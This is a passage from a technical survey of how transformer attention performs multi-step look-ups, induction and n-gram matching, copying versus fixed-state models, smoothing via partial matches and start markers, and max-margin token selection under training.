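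*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives a construction that follows a chain of k look-ups in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, with one head per layer and a constant embedding dimension. Eleven layers are therefore enough for a chain of 1,000 look-ups, because one more look-up can double the number of steps already combined. If every position already has the result of two steps, the next look-up combines two such results into four steps, and the one after that gives eight.

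We can't expect to do much better. The depth has to grow at least in proportion to log k if k grows as a power of the text's length, no faster than its square root, and the number of heads times the dimension stays well below k. The proof also assumes a conjecture from distributed computing, which implies that many machines with limited memory need a logarithmic number of rounds to tell one long cycle from two shorter ones.

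Muşat reaches a similar conclusion by tracking information. A chain of D steps needs at least log₃(2D) layers, because each layer can at most triple the number of chain tokens whose information one position holds. The proof assumes that one position can attend to another only if they already share some information, and that it then receives everything stored there. For five steps, the minimum is three layers; the construction above uses four. For one step, the bound allows a single layer, so it is loose for short chains.

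More heads can't always replace depth, even with unlimited dimension and precision. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, prove that k heads in one attention-only layer can't solve (k + 1)-hop induction. They multiply out the softmax denominators, which leaves a sum of products that each involve at most k of the k + 1 relevant input bits. An alternating sum over all inputs then cancels every product, which contradicts what a correct answer would require. This result complements the INDEX argument, where enough precision could in principle make up for having too few heads.

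Even when a suitable network exists, it may be hard to train. Muşat trained 64 small transformers with one to eight layers to output only the end of a three-step chain, and none learned to do it. Models with enough layers did learn chains when their training target included every intermediate token. Three 12-layer models that solved a three-step chain each used four heads, although three would have been enough.

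These results concern ordinary attention, which compares every pair of positions. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) describes an approximate method that needs less computation. This method also solves k-hop induction with depth proportional to log k, and its width grows more slowly than the text's length.

### Matching on several preceding tokens

An induction head can also match on more than one token, which helps when the current token is as common as "the". The general task is to find all earlier occurrences of the last k tokens and work out how often each token came next. The last head should therefore spread its weight evenly over all the matches.

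The obvious design for matching on k tokens has k heads in the first layer, each looking back a different distance, from one place to k places. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, found that trained models needed fewer heads. A model with two layers and one head per layer learned to match on four tokens, and a three-layer model learned to match on eight, the longest context they tried. They then looked for constructions that could explain this.

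| Source | Layers | Heads | Other parts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaraman and colleagues | 2 | k in the first layer, 1 in the second | none |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ + 1 | 1 per layer | none |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | 3 | 1 per layer | feed-forward networks, layer normalisation |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) | 2 | 1 per layer | feed-forward networks, layer normalisation |

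(The published theorem for the second row gives one layer fewer, but this would make one small layer enough for k = 1. The proof also needs a final layer to do the matching.)

All four constructions encode positions by their distance from the current token. The first two use attention alone. The other two add layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, and use a head's soft weights to store the order of the tokens. The head weights the last k tokens in proportion to 1, 3, 9 and so on, from newest to oldest. For k = 3, the context A B C becomes a blend of 9/13 A, 3/13 B and 1/13 C. The weights act like place values in a number, so different contexts give different blends. A later head searches for an earlier position with the same blend.

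Without normalisation, this search can give the wrong context a higher score than the correct one. Leaving out the common factor of 1/13, A B C has the coordinates (9, 3, 1) and A A C has (12, 0, 1). The dot product of A B C with itself is 91, but with A A C it is 109. After we rescale both vectors to length 1, the correct match scores 1 and the wrong one about 0.95. Multiplying the scores by a large factor then puts nearly all the weight on exact matches. In these constructions, soft composition in one layer produces the address that a later layer uses for hard retrieval.

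Each extra token triples the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, so the number of bits per parameter has to grow with k. It also has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. This precision is enough to keep the error within a constant divided by the text's length.

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that a one-layer model must be large to do this task. If it is to match on three tokens in a text of length T with an error of at most 1/(3T), its number of heads plus its dimension must grow nearly in proportion to T. This holds even if the model has feed-forward networks and layer normalisation.

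Their lower bounds for deeper attention-only models rely on the assumption that every layer except the last attends purely by position. Under this assumption, a two-layer model with k − 3 or fewer heads in its first layer can't give its highest weight to exactly the places where all k tokens match. The assumption fits the trained model they examined for k = 1, but for larger k they saw some dependence on the tokens themselves.

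The theory of training is much less complete. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that gradient descent finds the solution for k = 1 in a simplified model, but leaves open whether it does so for longer contexts.

### Why a fixed-size memory struggles to copy

A transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory grows with the text. Recurrent networks and state-space models instead update a fixed-size state after each token, so processing long texts takes much less computation. But any information they use from earlier tokens has to fit into that state.

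Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, showed what this means for copying. Suppose that a model reads L random tokens from a vocabulary of size D and then has to repeat them. There are Dᴸ possible texts. Once the model has read the text, its state determines everything it outputs, so it can copy at most as many different texts as it has possible states. Its probability of failure is at least

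1 − (number of states) / Dᴸ

A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits if all tokens are equally likely, so the state has room for about 2,000 tokens. Ordinary text is more predictable, so more of it would fit if compressed.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also use the INDEX problem to obtain a similar limit for looking up a numbered position in a list. The state after the list serves as Alice's message, so it needs at least one bit per position. This limit depends on the number coming after the list. If the number came first, the model could wait for the right token and store only that. Recurrent models have advantages on other tasks, such as checking whether brackets balance when the nesting has a fixed maximum depth. A recurrent model can do this with a state of constant size, while a one-layer transformer needs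 a size that grows with the length of the input.

A two-layer transformer can copy random text by finding where the last few tokens appeared earlier and outputting the token that came next. The dimension it needs grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but the method fails if the same run of tokens occurs twice. Jelassi and colleagues found evidence that trained transformers copy this way, since their accuracy fell when the text contained long repeated runs.

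Transformers also learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth of the examples that the best fixed-state model needed. State size alone can't explain this gap, since it also appeared with strings short enough to fit in a large state. Among public models, Pythia transformers were much better than Mamba state-space models of similar size at looking up a number in a phone book given as input, although the Mamba models predicted ordinary text better.

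### Models that mix the two

Since then, many developers have built hybrid models, which place a few softmax attention layers among layers that use less compute and have a fixed-size memory. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) traced retrieval in several kinds of model to pairs of heads. A gather head collects the contents of a segment, such as one answer option in a multiple-choice question, at the segment's last token. In a later layer, an aggregate head attends among these last tokens and puts most of its weight on the relevant one. As in the induction circuit, the first head adds information to the positions that the second head searches.

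Researchers cut Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer from Meta, to about 4 billion parameters and kept only one attention head in each of its last two layers. The smaller model still scored 66% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Without either of these two heads, it scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Its scores on knowledge tests that didn't require choosing a letter hardly changed.

Pruning partly causes this dependence on a single head. On a look-up task with 20 key-value pairs, the full model scored 85.6%. It still scored 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head, so other heads must have contributed to the look-up.

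State-space models developed the same two steps, but they spread weight more smoothly, so some of it fell on neighbouring tokens. The pruned Llama reached 98% of its MMLU score with one aggregate head, while the pruned Falcon-Mamba-7B needed four to reach 86% of its score. In the hybrid Zamba2-7B, the aggregate heads were in the attention layers. Disabling nine of them lowered the MMLU score from 64.3% to 34.9%.

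If so few heads do most of the retrieval, a model may not need many attention heads. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) tested this in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* by replacing most of a transformer's attention heads with recurrent ones and training the result to imitate the original. They kept the attention heads whose removal most reduced accuracy on a look-up task.

| Heads kept in Llama-3.2-1B (of 512) | Accuracy on key–value look-up | Average on retrieval-heavy tests, relative to the original |
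|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% | 49.2% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 95.8% |

The hybrid matched the original on the knowledge tests even with no attention heads. This is strong evidence that most heads in these small models don't need full access to earlier tokens, at least for the tasks in the study.

The fixed-memory layers in a hybrid also contribute to retrieval. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) tested hybrids from the Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 families on prompts with eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and a question about one of them. The paper calls all layers that compress the past into a fixed-size state linear attention. Removing only the first linear-attention layer reduced accuracy from nearly 1 to 0.05 or less, even though every softmax layer was still in place.

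This result is less specific to retrieval than it seems. Silencing the attention in the first three layers of Qwen3.5-9B left the model hardly able to predict ordinary articles. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.6 to 1,059. Replacing those layers with a linear map that works on each token separately restored retrieval accuracy to 1.00. For this task, then, the early layers only have to put each token's identity into a form that later layers can use.

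A later group of linear-attention layers has a more specific role. In Qwen3.5-9B, it comes just before the softmax layer where retrieval first appears. Zeng and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with the same pairs but different questions, and copied this group's output at the last position from the first prompt into the second. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question. Copying only the group's recurrent states had the same effect.

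These layers mainly affect the softmax layer's query. When the researchers recomputed the query without them, the softmax layer gave the right pair the most attention on only about half of the prompts. It did so on every prompt when the researchers recomputed the keys without these layers.

This division of labour is consistent with the limits on fixed-size memory, because the recurrent state only has to hold which key the question is about, while the softmax layer has direct access to all the pairs. Removing the group altogether left the model's accuracy at 1.00, because later softmax layers made up for the loss. In Granite 4.0 1B, which has less redundancy, removing the corresponding group reduced accuracy to 0.

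## Do induction heads copy one match or average over many?

A common token such as "the" may have occurred hundreds of times in a text, followed by many different words. In the induction task of Sanford and colleagues, only the latest match counts. But a language model has to give a probability for every possible next token, and older matches are evidence too. In small transformers trained to estimate such probabilities, induction heads average over many matches, often including partial ones.

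### Counting continuations

In the sequence A B A C A B A, the current token is the last A. The three earlier As were followed by B, C and B. In the hard limit, an ordinary induction head gives all three matches the same score, so each gets a weight of 1/3. The head then outputs a mix of 2/3 B and 1/3 C, the proportions in which the two tokens have followed A so far. A head that copied only the latest match would give B a probability of 1.

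These proportions are the best fit to the data if the text comes from a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the last k tokens. Suppose that k is 1 and that after A comes B with probability p and C with probability 1 − p. The three continuations then have a joint probability of

p × (1 − p) × p = p² − p³

The slope of this curve, 2p − 3p², is 0 at p = 2/3, where the probability is highest. The same argument works for any number of tokens. If token m has followed the current context N(m) times, the logarithm of the joint probability is the sum of N(m) ln p(m) over all tokens. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one token to another can't increase this sum, so N(m)/p(m) is the same for every token that has occurred. Since the probabilities sum to 1, p(m) is N(m) divided by the total number of matches. This is called the maximum-likelihood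 estimate, and Rajaraman and colleagues' constructions compute it for contexts of any length k.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, mostly with two or three possible tokens. Each sequence came from a new chain with random probabilities, so the model had to estimate those probabilities from the sequence itself. After passing through simpler strategies, the models predicted almost as well as the task allows. They had developed the usual induction circuit, in which the second layer attends to all the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one.

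The best possible prediction on this task adds 1 to every count, giving (N(m) + 1) / (N + |V|), where N is the number of matches and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The idealised circuit that Edelman and colleagues describe outputs the raw proportion, N(m)/N. The two are nearly the same for long texts but can differ a lot for short ones.

Chen and Goodman (1998), in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, use a text of three sentences to show how raw counts fail: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "She read a book by Cher". Counting pairs of words gives "John read a book" a probability of about 0.06, but "Cher read a book" gets 0 because "read" never follows "Cher" in the text. A language model's training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a single 0 for a token that does come next makes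 the loss infinite. Longer contexts make the problem worse. With 5 possible tokens there are 25 contexts of two tokens, and in a text of 64 tokens each appears only about 2.5 times on average. Methods for correcting such counts are called smoothing.

### N-gram heads

An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, and researchers call induction heads that match on one or more tokens in the same way "n-gram heads". Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, found such heads in transformers trained on invented languages. A random machine with 4 to 12 internal states generated each language, and the model had to predict the symbols in 10 to 20 strings from it. In a model with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token. Together they made the last two tokens available to the head in layer 5,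 which attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the same pair. The layer 5 head did not seem to favour places where the machine had been in the same state, although the state determines the next symbol.

Akyürek and colleagues also compared the predictions of a 12-layer transformer with those of simpler methods. They used total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. The transformer was 0.21 away from a 3-gram model and 0.36 away from the true probabilities. It came closest, at 0.16, to a small network that received only three sets of proportions: how often each token had occurred overall, after the last token, and after the last two tokens. This suggests that the transformer also combined evidence from contexts of different lengths, but the comparison doesn't show where in the 12 layers this happened.

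The team then built n-gram heads by hand, with equal attention to all exact matches, and inserted them into other models. Even this simple counting of matches helped a transformer with 340 million parameters trained on ordinary text, lowering its perplexity from 16.96 to 15.82. Longer matches contributed most of the gain in GLA, a model with a fixed-size memory. Heads that matched on one token lowered its perplexity from 15.65 to 15.54, while a set that matched on one, two and three tokens lowered it to 15.24.

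Akyürek and colleagues also trained small networks to read these statistics from the models' internal vectors. Proportions of continuations were easier to recover from transformers than from other architectures, but transformers had no clear advantage for raw counts. This is expected from hard averaging, because the head passes on the same proportions, such as 2/3 and 1/3, whether it has found 3 matches or 300, even though a good predictor should give much less weight to 3 matches.

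### Giving partial matches some weight

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out what an induction circuit computes when the scores in its second layer are not extremely large. Their construction has two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. Each layer appends its output to the vector at each position instead of adding it to that vector, which makes the circuit easier to read without changing what such a model can compute.

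The first layer has the usual k heads, each attending a different distance back. Their attention scores are so large that each head attends to exactly one token, so every position stores its own token and the k tokens before it.

The second layer has a single head. It compares the last k tokens of the text with the k tokens before each candidate position s. The match mask of s is the set of places where the two contexts agree:

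Mₛ = all r from 1 to k for which xₜ₋ᵣ₊₁ = xₛ₋ᵣ

Here t is the current position and x the token at a position. For r = 1, the head compares the current token with the token just before s; for r = 2, it compares the tokens one place further back. Each agreement adds a number βᵣ to the score, so before the softmax divides by the total, position s has the weight

wₛ = exp(sum of βᵣ over all r in Mₛ)

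The head copies the tokens at all candidate positions in proportion to these weights. The model's probability for token m is therefore

P(m) = (sum of wₛ over positions with token m) / (sum of wₛ over all positions)

Suppose the last two tokens are "on the" and β₁ and β₂ are both ln 4, or about 1.39. Each agreement then multiplies the weight by 4.

| Earlier text | Token to copy | Which tokens agree | Weight before normalisation |
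|---|---|---|---|
| on the mat | mat | both | 16 |
| under the table | table | only the more recent | 4 |
| on a chair | chair | only the older | 4 |
| with some tea | tea | neither | 1 |

If both β values were 10, a full match would outweigh a partial one by about 22,000 to 1, and the head would in effect count full matches. If both were 0, every position would have the same weight, and the head would output each token's overall frequency. At values in between, the head counts full matches, but other positions also contribute.

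With one token of context, the sequence A B A C A B A has six candidate positions, since the first is excluded for having no token before it. If each match has weight 4 and each non-match has weight 1, the weights sum to 15.

| Position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token there | B | A | C | A | B | A |
| Token before it | A | B | A | C | A | B |
| Hard attention weight | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
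| Soft attention weight | 4/15 | 1/15 | 4/15 | 1/15 | 4/15 | 1/15 |

Adding up the soft weights gives B a probability of 8/15, C 4/15 and A 3/15. A is a common token, and the soft head gives it some probability even though it has never followed A in this sequence.

### A mixture of n-gram models

The weight of 4 for a match is 1 + 3. We can therefore give every position a weight of 1 and then give the matches another 3. The first step produces the overall frequencies, A 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6, and accounts for 6/15 of the total weight. The second produces the exact count, B 2/3 and C 1/3, and accounts for the other 9/15. For B, the mixture is

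0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 8/15

Mixing predictions from longer and shorter contexts in this way is a classical method called Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, after its inventors. In an earlier paper under the same title, Chen and Goodman explain its advantage over adding a constant to every count. If neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou" occurs in a text, adding a constant makes them equally likely, even though "the" is a much more common word. Mixing in the overall word frequencies makes "burnish the" more likely.

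The same decomposition works for longer contexts. If all the β values are equal, let γ be eᵝ − 1. A position with j agreements has the weight (1 + γ)ʲ, which expands into one term for each subset of the agreements. The head's output is a mixture of simple models, one for each subset of the last k tokens. A subset of i tokens has a weight of γⁱ times the number of positions where at least those tokens agree. If there is no full match, the term for the whole context disappears and only the terms for smaller subsets remain. Katz back-off, another classical method, has an explicit rule for this and uses a shorter context only when the longer one has no count.

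The classical method, Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, shortens the context from the far end. After "on the", it also uses matches on "the" alone, but never matches on "on" followed by any word. The induction head must use both kinds of partial match, because the β values add up in the score. If a full match weighs 4 times as much as a match on "the" alone, then a match on "on" alone must weigh 4 times as much as no match.

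The other difference is how each method sets its mixing weights. D'Angelo and colleagues contrast the fixed weights of Jelinek–Mercer smoothing with the transformer's weights, which adapt to each sequence. The simplest version of Jelinek–Mercer smoothing does use fixed weights, but Chen and Goodman describe a common version that groups contexts by how often they have occurred and fits a separate weight for each group. Both methods can therefore rely more on a context that has occurred more often. The head has less freedom, because its β values and the counts determine all its mixing weights.

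This lack of freedom causes a problem in long texts. Repeating the example's pattern a thousand times would give us far more evidence about what follows A, but the numbers of matches and non-matches would grow in proportion, so the overall frequencies would still make up about 40% of the mixture. The mixture approaches the exact proportions only if β grows with the length of the text.

### The start marker as extra counts

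A start marker, or beginning-of-sequence token, gives the circuit another way to smooth. In the construction, its vector contains 1/|V| of every token in the vocabulary, and the second-layer head gives it the same score κ whatever the text. The prediction becomes

P(m) = (e^κ / |V| + sum of wₛ over positions with token m) / (e^κ + sum of wₛ over all positions)

D'Angelo and colleagues then set κ so that the marker weighs as much as α|V| full matches. If β grows very large, partial matches disappear and the formula turns into

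P(m) = (N(m) + α) / (N + α|V|)

The marker has the same effect as α extra occurrences of every possible continuation, which statisticians call pseudo-counts. With α = 1, the resulting prediction is optimal for the chains that Edelman and colleagues used. The example has three possible tokens, so the marker counts as three extra matches, one each for A, B and C.

| How the head weighs the matches | A | B | C |
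|---|---|---|---|
| Latest match only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All exact matches equally | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A match weighs 4, a non-match 1 | 3/15 | 8/15 | 4/15 |
| Exact matches plus start marker (α = 1) | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

With 3 matches, the marker gets half of the attention weight, while with 300 it would get about 1%. The prediction therefore depends on the number of matches, which a plain average ignores. The marker can serve as an attention sink when nothing matches, but here it takes some of the weight even when there are good matches.

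Soft matching and the marker fail in different cases. If the vocabulary had a fourth token, D, that wasn't in the text, soft matching would give it a probability of 0, because it only gives weight to tokens in the text. The marker would give it 1/7. But the marker spreads its share evenly, so it has the weakness that Chen and Goodman illustrate with "burnish thou". They found that adding a constant performs poorly on real text.

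Soft matching can roughly imitate pseudo-counts if the continuations of partial matches average out to an even spread. D'Angelo and colleagues derive the β this takes, assuming that all contexts are equally common and independent of each other. For one token of context and a text of T tokens, it is

β = ln(1 + (T − 2) / (α|V|))

In their more general formula, with two tokens of context, five possible tokens and α = 1, one agreement multiplies the weight by about 8 in a text of 64 tokens and by about 85 in a text of 1,024. The marker needs no adjustment for text length because it always counts as the same number of matches.

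### What trained models learn

D'Angelo and colleagues tested the theory on chains with five possible tokens, where each token depends on the previous two. In the independent version, they drew the next-token probabilities for each of the 25 contexts separately, with every set of probabilities equally likely. Seeing what follows "A B" therefore doesn't help predict what follows "C B". In the hierarchical version, the probabilities for "A B" and "C B" vary around a common set for B, and those for single tokens vary around a common base. The researchers set the strength of this link so that knowing the probabilities for B would count as much as five observations of "A B".

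One experiment compared three kinds of model. In the first, everything except the β values was fixed according to the construction. The second had the same architecture, but all its attention and output weights were trainable. The third was a standard two-layer transformer with 64-dimensional vectors, feed-forward networks and layer normalisation. Training ran for a million steps, and the loss covered only the token after the end of each sequence. The experiment measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

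| Chains | Start marker | Second-layer attention in trained models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | no | full and partial matches | close to the best possible |
| Independent | yes | full matches and the marker | close to the best possible |
| Hierarchical | yes | full and partial matches | better than adding any of the constants tested |

On independent chains without a marker, setting β to 100 reproduced plain counting and its large errors on short sequences. Raising β with length according to the formula brought the construction's predictions close to the best possible, and trained models did about as well. Partial matches carry no real information about these chains, and the model uses them only to keep its predictions from becoming too confident. When a marker was available, the trained models relied on pseudo-counts instead of partial matches.

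On hierarchical chains, partial matches are informative, and the trained models used them even with a marker. The construction, with only β₁ and β₂ trained, predicted about as well as the two fully trained models. Because the construction can do little besides soft matching, this is the best evidence that soft matching explains the trained models' performance.

Training also put more weight on the more recent token (β₁ > β₂). This makes sense for hierarchical chains, where contexts that share their latest token have related continuations, while contexts that share only the older token generally don't. It is still an open question whether the learned values are the best ones for either kind of chain.

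The accuracy result on hierarchical chains is weaker than it looks. The baselines there added a constant to every count, which ignores the relation that the researchers built into the data. A comparison with Jelinek–Mercer smoothing would have been more demanding. The researchers also show the errors only as curves, so we can judge only roughly how close the models come to each other. They trained separate models for nine lengths from 32 to 1,024 tokens, so each could learn β values suited to its own length, whereas a language model has to make predictions at every length with the same parameters.

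On hierarchical chains, the standard transformer's attention patterns closely matched the construction. Two heads in the first layer learned to attend one and two places back, and the head in the second layer spread its weight over full and partial matches. The researchers helped the model by fixing the marker's vector to the even blend that the theory requires. The construction also differs slightly from an ordinary model because it outputs probabilities directly instead of passing logits through a softmax. Edelman and colleagues note the same difference in their own construction and report that a simple rescaling of the output can bring the loss close to the optimum.

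A more important difference is that natural text contains related words, whereas in these chains no pair of different tokens is more alike than any other, because exchanging the names of two tokens changes nothing. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that, in an idealised form of training that starts from symmetric parameters, the second layer of their simplified model can then only test whether two tokens are identical. But the translation head that Olsson and colleagues found seems to match words with similar meanings. Partial matching in a language model could therefore involve similar tokens as well as shorter contexts.

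### When contexts share less visible structure

Partial matching helps when related contexts have a token in common. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) tested transformers on chains whose contexts are related in other ways. In one experiment, each token stood for a pair of hidden values, each following its own chain, and the code linking pairs to tokens changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, a predictor that used smoothed counts without using the hidden structure lost 0.124 bits per token more than a predictor given the true probabilities. Two-layer transformers did slightly worse, with excess losses of 0.134 and 0.143 bits. Eight-layer models with more training reached 0.040 bits, close to the 0.038 of the best possible predictor not given the probabilities. Two layers were therefore enough for something like smoothed counting, but finding the hidden structure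 took more depth and training.

Feder and Urbanke also looked at predictions after a token that had just appeared for the first time, when an induction head has no exact match to copy from. The transformer used other contexts only where they were useful. If all contexts shared a preference for certain tokens, it did 0.793 bits better than an even guess after 64 tokens. If they shared no such preference, it gained less than 0.0005 bits.

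### Hard in the first layer, softer in the second

In all these small circuits, the first layer comes close to hard retrieval. D'Angelo and colleagues initialized the first layer of some models with this pattern, while Edelman and colleagues' models developed it from uniform attention. The second layer has to estimate probabilities, and how soft it becomes depends on the data and the presence of a start marker. Partial matches may also explain part of what exact matching left unexplained about the induction head in Adam Scherlis's replication, although Scherlis's experiment did not test this.

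The term "copying head" therefore covers a range of behaviour. Such a head may repeat a single token, count the continuations of many exact matches, or average over most of the text with more weight on the better matches. Softer matching also occurs outside artificial chains. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found that copying heads in Mistral-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text, give more attention to longer matches.

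## What does training teach a single attention layer to retrieve and to blend?

The transformers that D'Angelo and colleagues trained used partial matches on some kinds of data and ignored them on others. Li and colleagues proved how the training data determine which tokens receive weight in a single attention layer. If the examples consistently favour one token over another, the less favoured token's weight falls towards 0 whenever both are present, which is hard retrieval. If the examples conflict over which token to favour, the tokens share the weight, which is soft composition.

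### A layer with one trainable matrix

The layer reads a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Its query comes from the last token, and a single matrix W replaces the separate query and key matrices. If eⱼ is the embedding of token j and the last token is k, the attention score of j is

sⱼ = eⱼᵀ W eₖ

A softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The value matrix is the identity, so the layer outputs a weighted average of the input tokens' embeddings. A fixed output head then gives every possible next token a final score. For each candidate token, the head returns 1 for that token's own embedding and 0 for any other, so the final score is the total attention weight on that token's copies in the input. Copying is therefore built into the layer, and training only changes where it attends.

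Training minimises the average of the log-loss:

loss = −ln (total attention weight on the correct next token)

The loss is 0 if all the weight falls on the correct token and 0.69 if half does, and it grows without limit as that share approaches 0. Li and colleagues assume that the correct token always occurs in the input, because the layer can only output tokens that appear there.

The layer receives no information about positions except which token is last, so its parameters amount to a table with one score for each pair of a token and a last token. If a token with score sⱼ occurs m times in the input, its total weight is proportional to m exp(sⱼ).

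Consider a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with the one-hot embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every training input contains a and b once each and ends in c. The correct next token is a in three cases out of four and b in the fourth. If all scores start at 0, each token has a weight of 1/3. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, then changes each token's score in proportion to

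(share of examples in which the token is correct) − (its attention weight)

In the first step this is 3/4 − 1/3 for a, 1/4 − 1/3 for b and 0 − 1/3 for c. So a's score rises, b's falls slightly and c's falls faster. The changes would stop only if the weights were exactly 3/4, 1/4 and 0. When a's score is ln 3 above b's, a's weight is three times b's, and training settles on that gap. But a softmax weight can't be exactly 0, so c's score keeps falling relative to the others, ever more slowly. The same update rule therefore blends a and b and suppresses c.

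### Why the parameters settle on a direction

W never reaches a final value, because the gap between c and the other tokens keeps growing. It does settle on a direction, and the way to find this direction comes from the support vector machine (SVM), a much older method for separating two groups of points. Many lines may separate the groups, and an SVM chooses the one whose distance to the nearest point is largest. This distance is the margin. For a line through the origin, the SVM solves

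minimise ‖w‖ subject to yᵢ (w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every point i

Here xᵢ is a point, yᵢ is 1 for one group and −1 for the other, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The nearest point is 1/‖w‖ from the line, so the shortest w gives the widest margin.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that gradient descent finds the same direction in logistic regression, a standard classification method whose loss has no explicit margin term. Researchers call such a preference an implicit bias because it comes from the training method rather than an explicit requirement. It arises because a point's loss shrinks roughly exponentially with its distance from the line. If w has length 20, a point at a distance of 0.5 contributes a loss of about exp(−10), while a point at a distance of 1 contributes about exp(−20), roughly 22,000 times less. Nearly all the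 remaining gradient therefore comes from the nearest points, and each step moves the line away from them. Soudry and colleagues also showed that the direction converges very slowly.

Attention contains exponentials too, in the softmax. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, used this to connect attention with SVMs. They studied a simplified layer that classifies whole inputs with a trainable query p. A fixed output vector gives each token a value, and the layer outputs the weighted average of these values. No average can exceed its largest member, so the layer does best when all the weight falls on the token with the best value. They proved that p grows without limit if training starts close enough to a suitable direction, and that its direction converges to the solution of

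minimise ‖p‖ subject to p · (k_selected − k_other) ≥ 1 for every other token in every input

where each k is a token's key. In one of their illustrations, the best token has the key (−0.1, 1) and the other two have (0, 0) and (1, 0). The shortest p that satisfies both conditions is about (−0.10, 0.99). It gives the best token a score of 1 and the others scores of 0 and −0.10. Only the key at (0, 0) limits the solution; we could move the one at (1, 0) further to the right without changing it. As p grows in this direction, the best token takes nearly all the weight.

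Attention selects one token, but in general that token may be better only than its closest rivals, not the best in the whole input. Tarzanagh and colleagues saw a similar trend when they trained an image classifier, a vision transformer, for 400 passes through the data. As the query-key matrix of its last layer grew, attention concentrated on fewer patches of the image. They measured this by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 1 if a single patch has all the weight and 256 if all 256 patches have equal weight. The trend agrees with the theory but doesn't confirm its more specific prediction about the direction of the parameters.

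Most of the same team then considered blends in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023). If a nonlinear network processes the attention layer's output, a blend of several tokens can be better than any single one. They conjectured that the query-key matrix then splits into two parts. One grows in a fixed direction and removes the unwanted tokens, while the other stays finite and sets the proportions of the rest. In random trials with a small network after the attention layer, the two-part formula had an average correlation of more than 0.99 with the trained matrix in the higher dimensions they tested, while a formula that allowed only one selected token did much worse.

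To apply the formula, however, they first had to inspect the trained layer to see which tokens it had selected and in what proportions. Li and colleagues predict both from the training data. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) places their work among papers that link attention to SVMs. Most of these papers train only the attention weights of a single layer.

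### Which tokens take priority

Li and colleagues group the training examples by their last token, because the layer has a separate list of scores for each last token. They draw a token-priority graph for each group. Its nodes are the tokens in the group's examples, and each example adds an arrow from the correct next token to every other token in the input. An arrow from a to b therefore means that a was the correct next token in at least one example whose input also contained b.

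Two tokens belong to the same strongly connected component if we can follow arrows from each of them to the other. A component can consist of a single token. If an arrow leads from i to j and no path leads back, i has strict priority over j.

| Training examples | Arrows between a, b and d | Components |
|---|---|---|
| a b c, followed by a three times and by b once | a → b, b → a | {a, b} above {c} |
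| a b c, always followed by a | a → b | {a} above {b} and {c} |
| a b c, followed by a; b d c, followed by b | a → b, b → d | {a} above {b}, which is above {c} and {d} |
| a b c, followed by a; b d c, followed by b; d a c, followed by d | a → b, b → d, d → a | {a, b, d} above {c} |

Every correct token in the table also has an arrow to c, the last token. If c is never correct, no arrow leads from c, so it stays at the bottom.

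Priorities are transitive. If a has priority over b and b over d, then a must score higher than d, even if the two never occur together in training. If the layer later receives the input "a d c", it will therefore attend to a.

This transitivity prevents the layer from fitting examples that form a circle, as in the last row. Each of the three inputs there has only one answer, so a larger model could learn to predict it with certainty. But this layer has only one score per token and can't put a above b, b above d and d above a. If the three inputs are equally common, the best it can do is give all three tokens the same score, which splits the weight evenly in each pair. Soft composition can therefore come from a limitation of the layer as well as from real uncertainty in the data.

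Chess ratings have the same structure. If we choose ratings to make a set of results as probable as possible, a player who has won every game has no finite best rating, because raising it always makes the results slightly more probable. All the players get finite ratings if a chain of defeats leads from every player to every other player.

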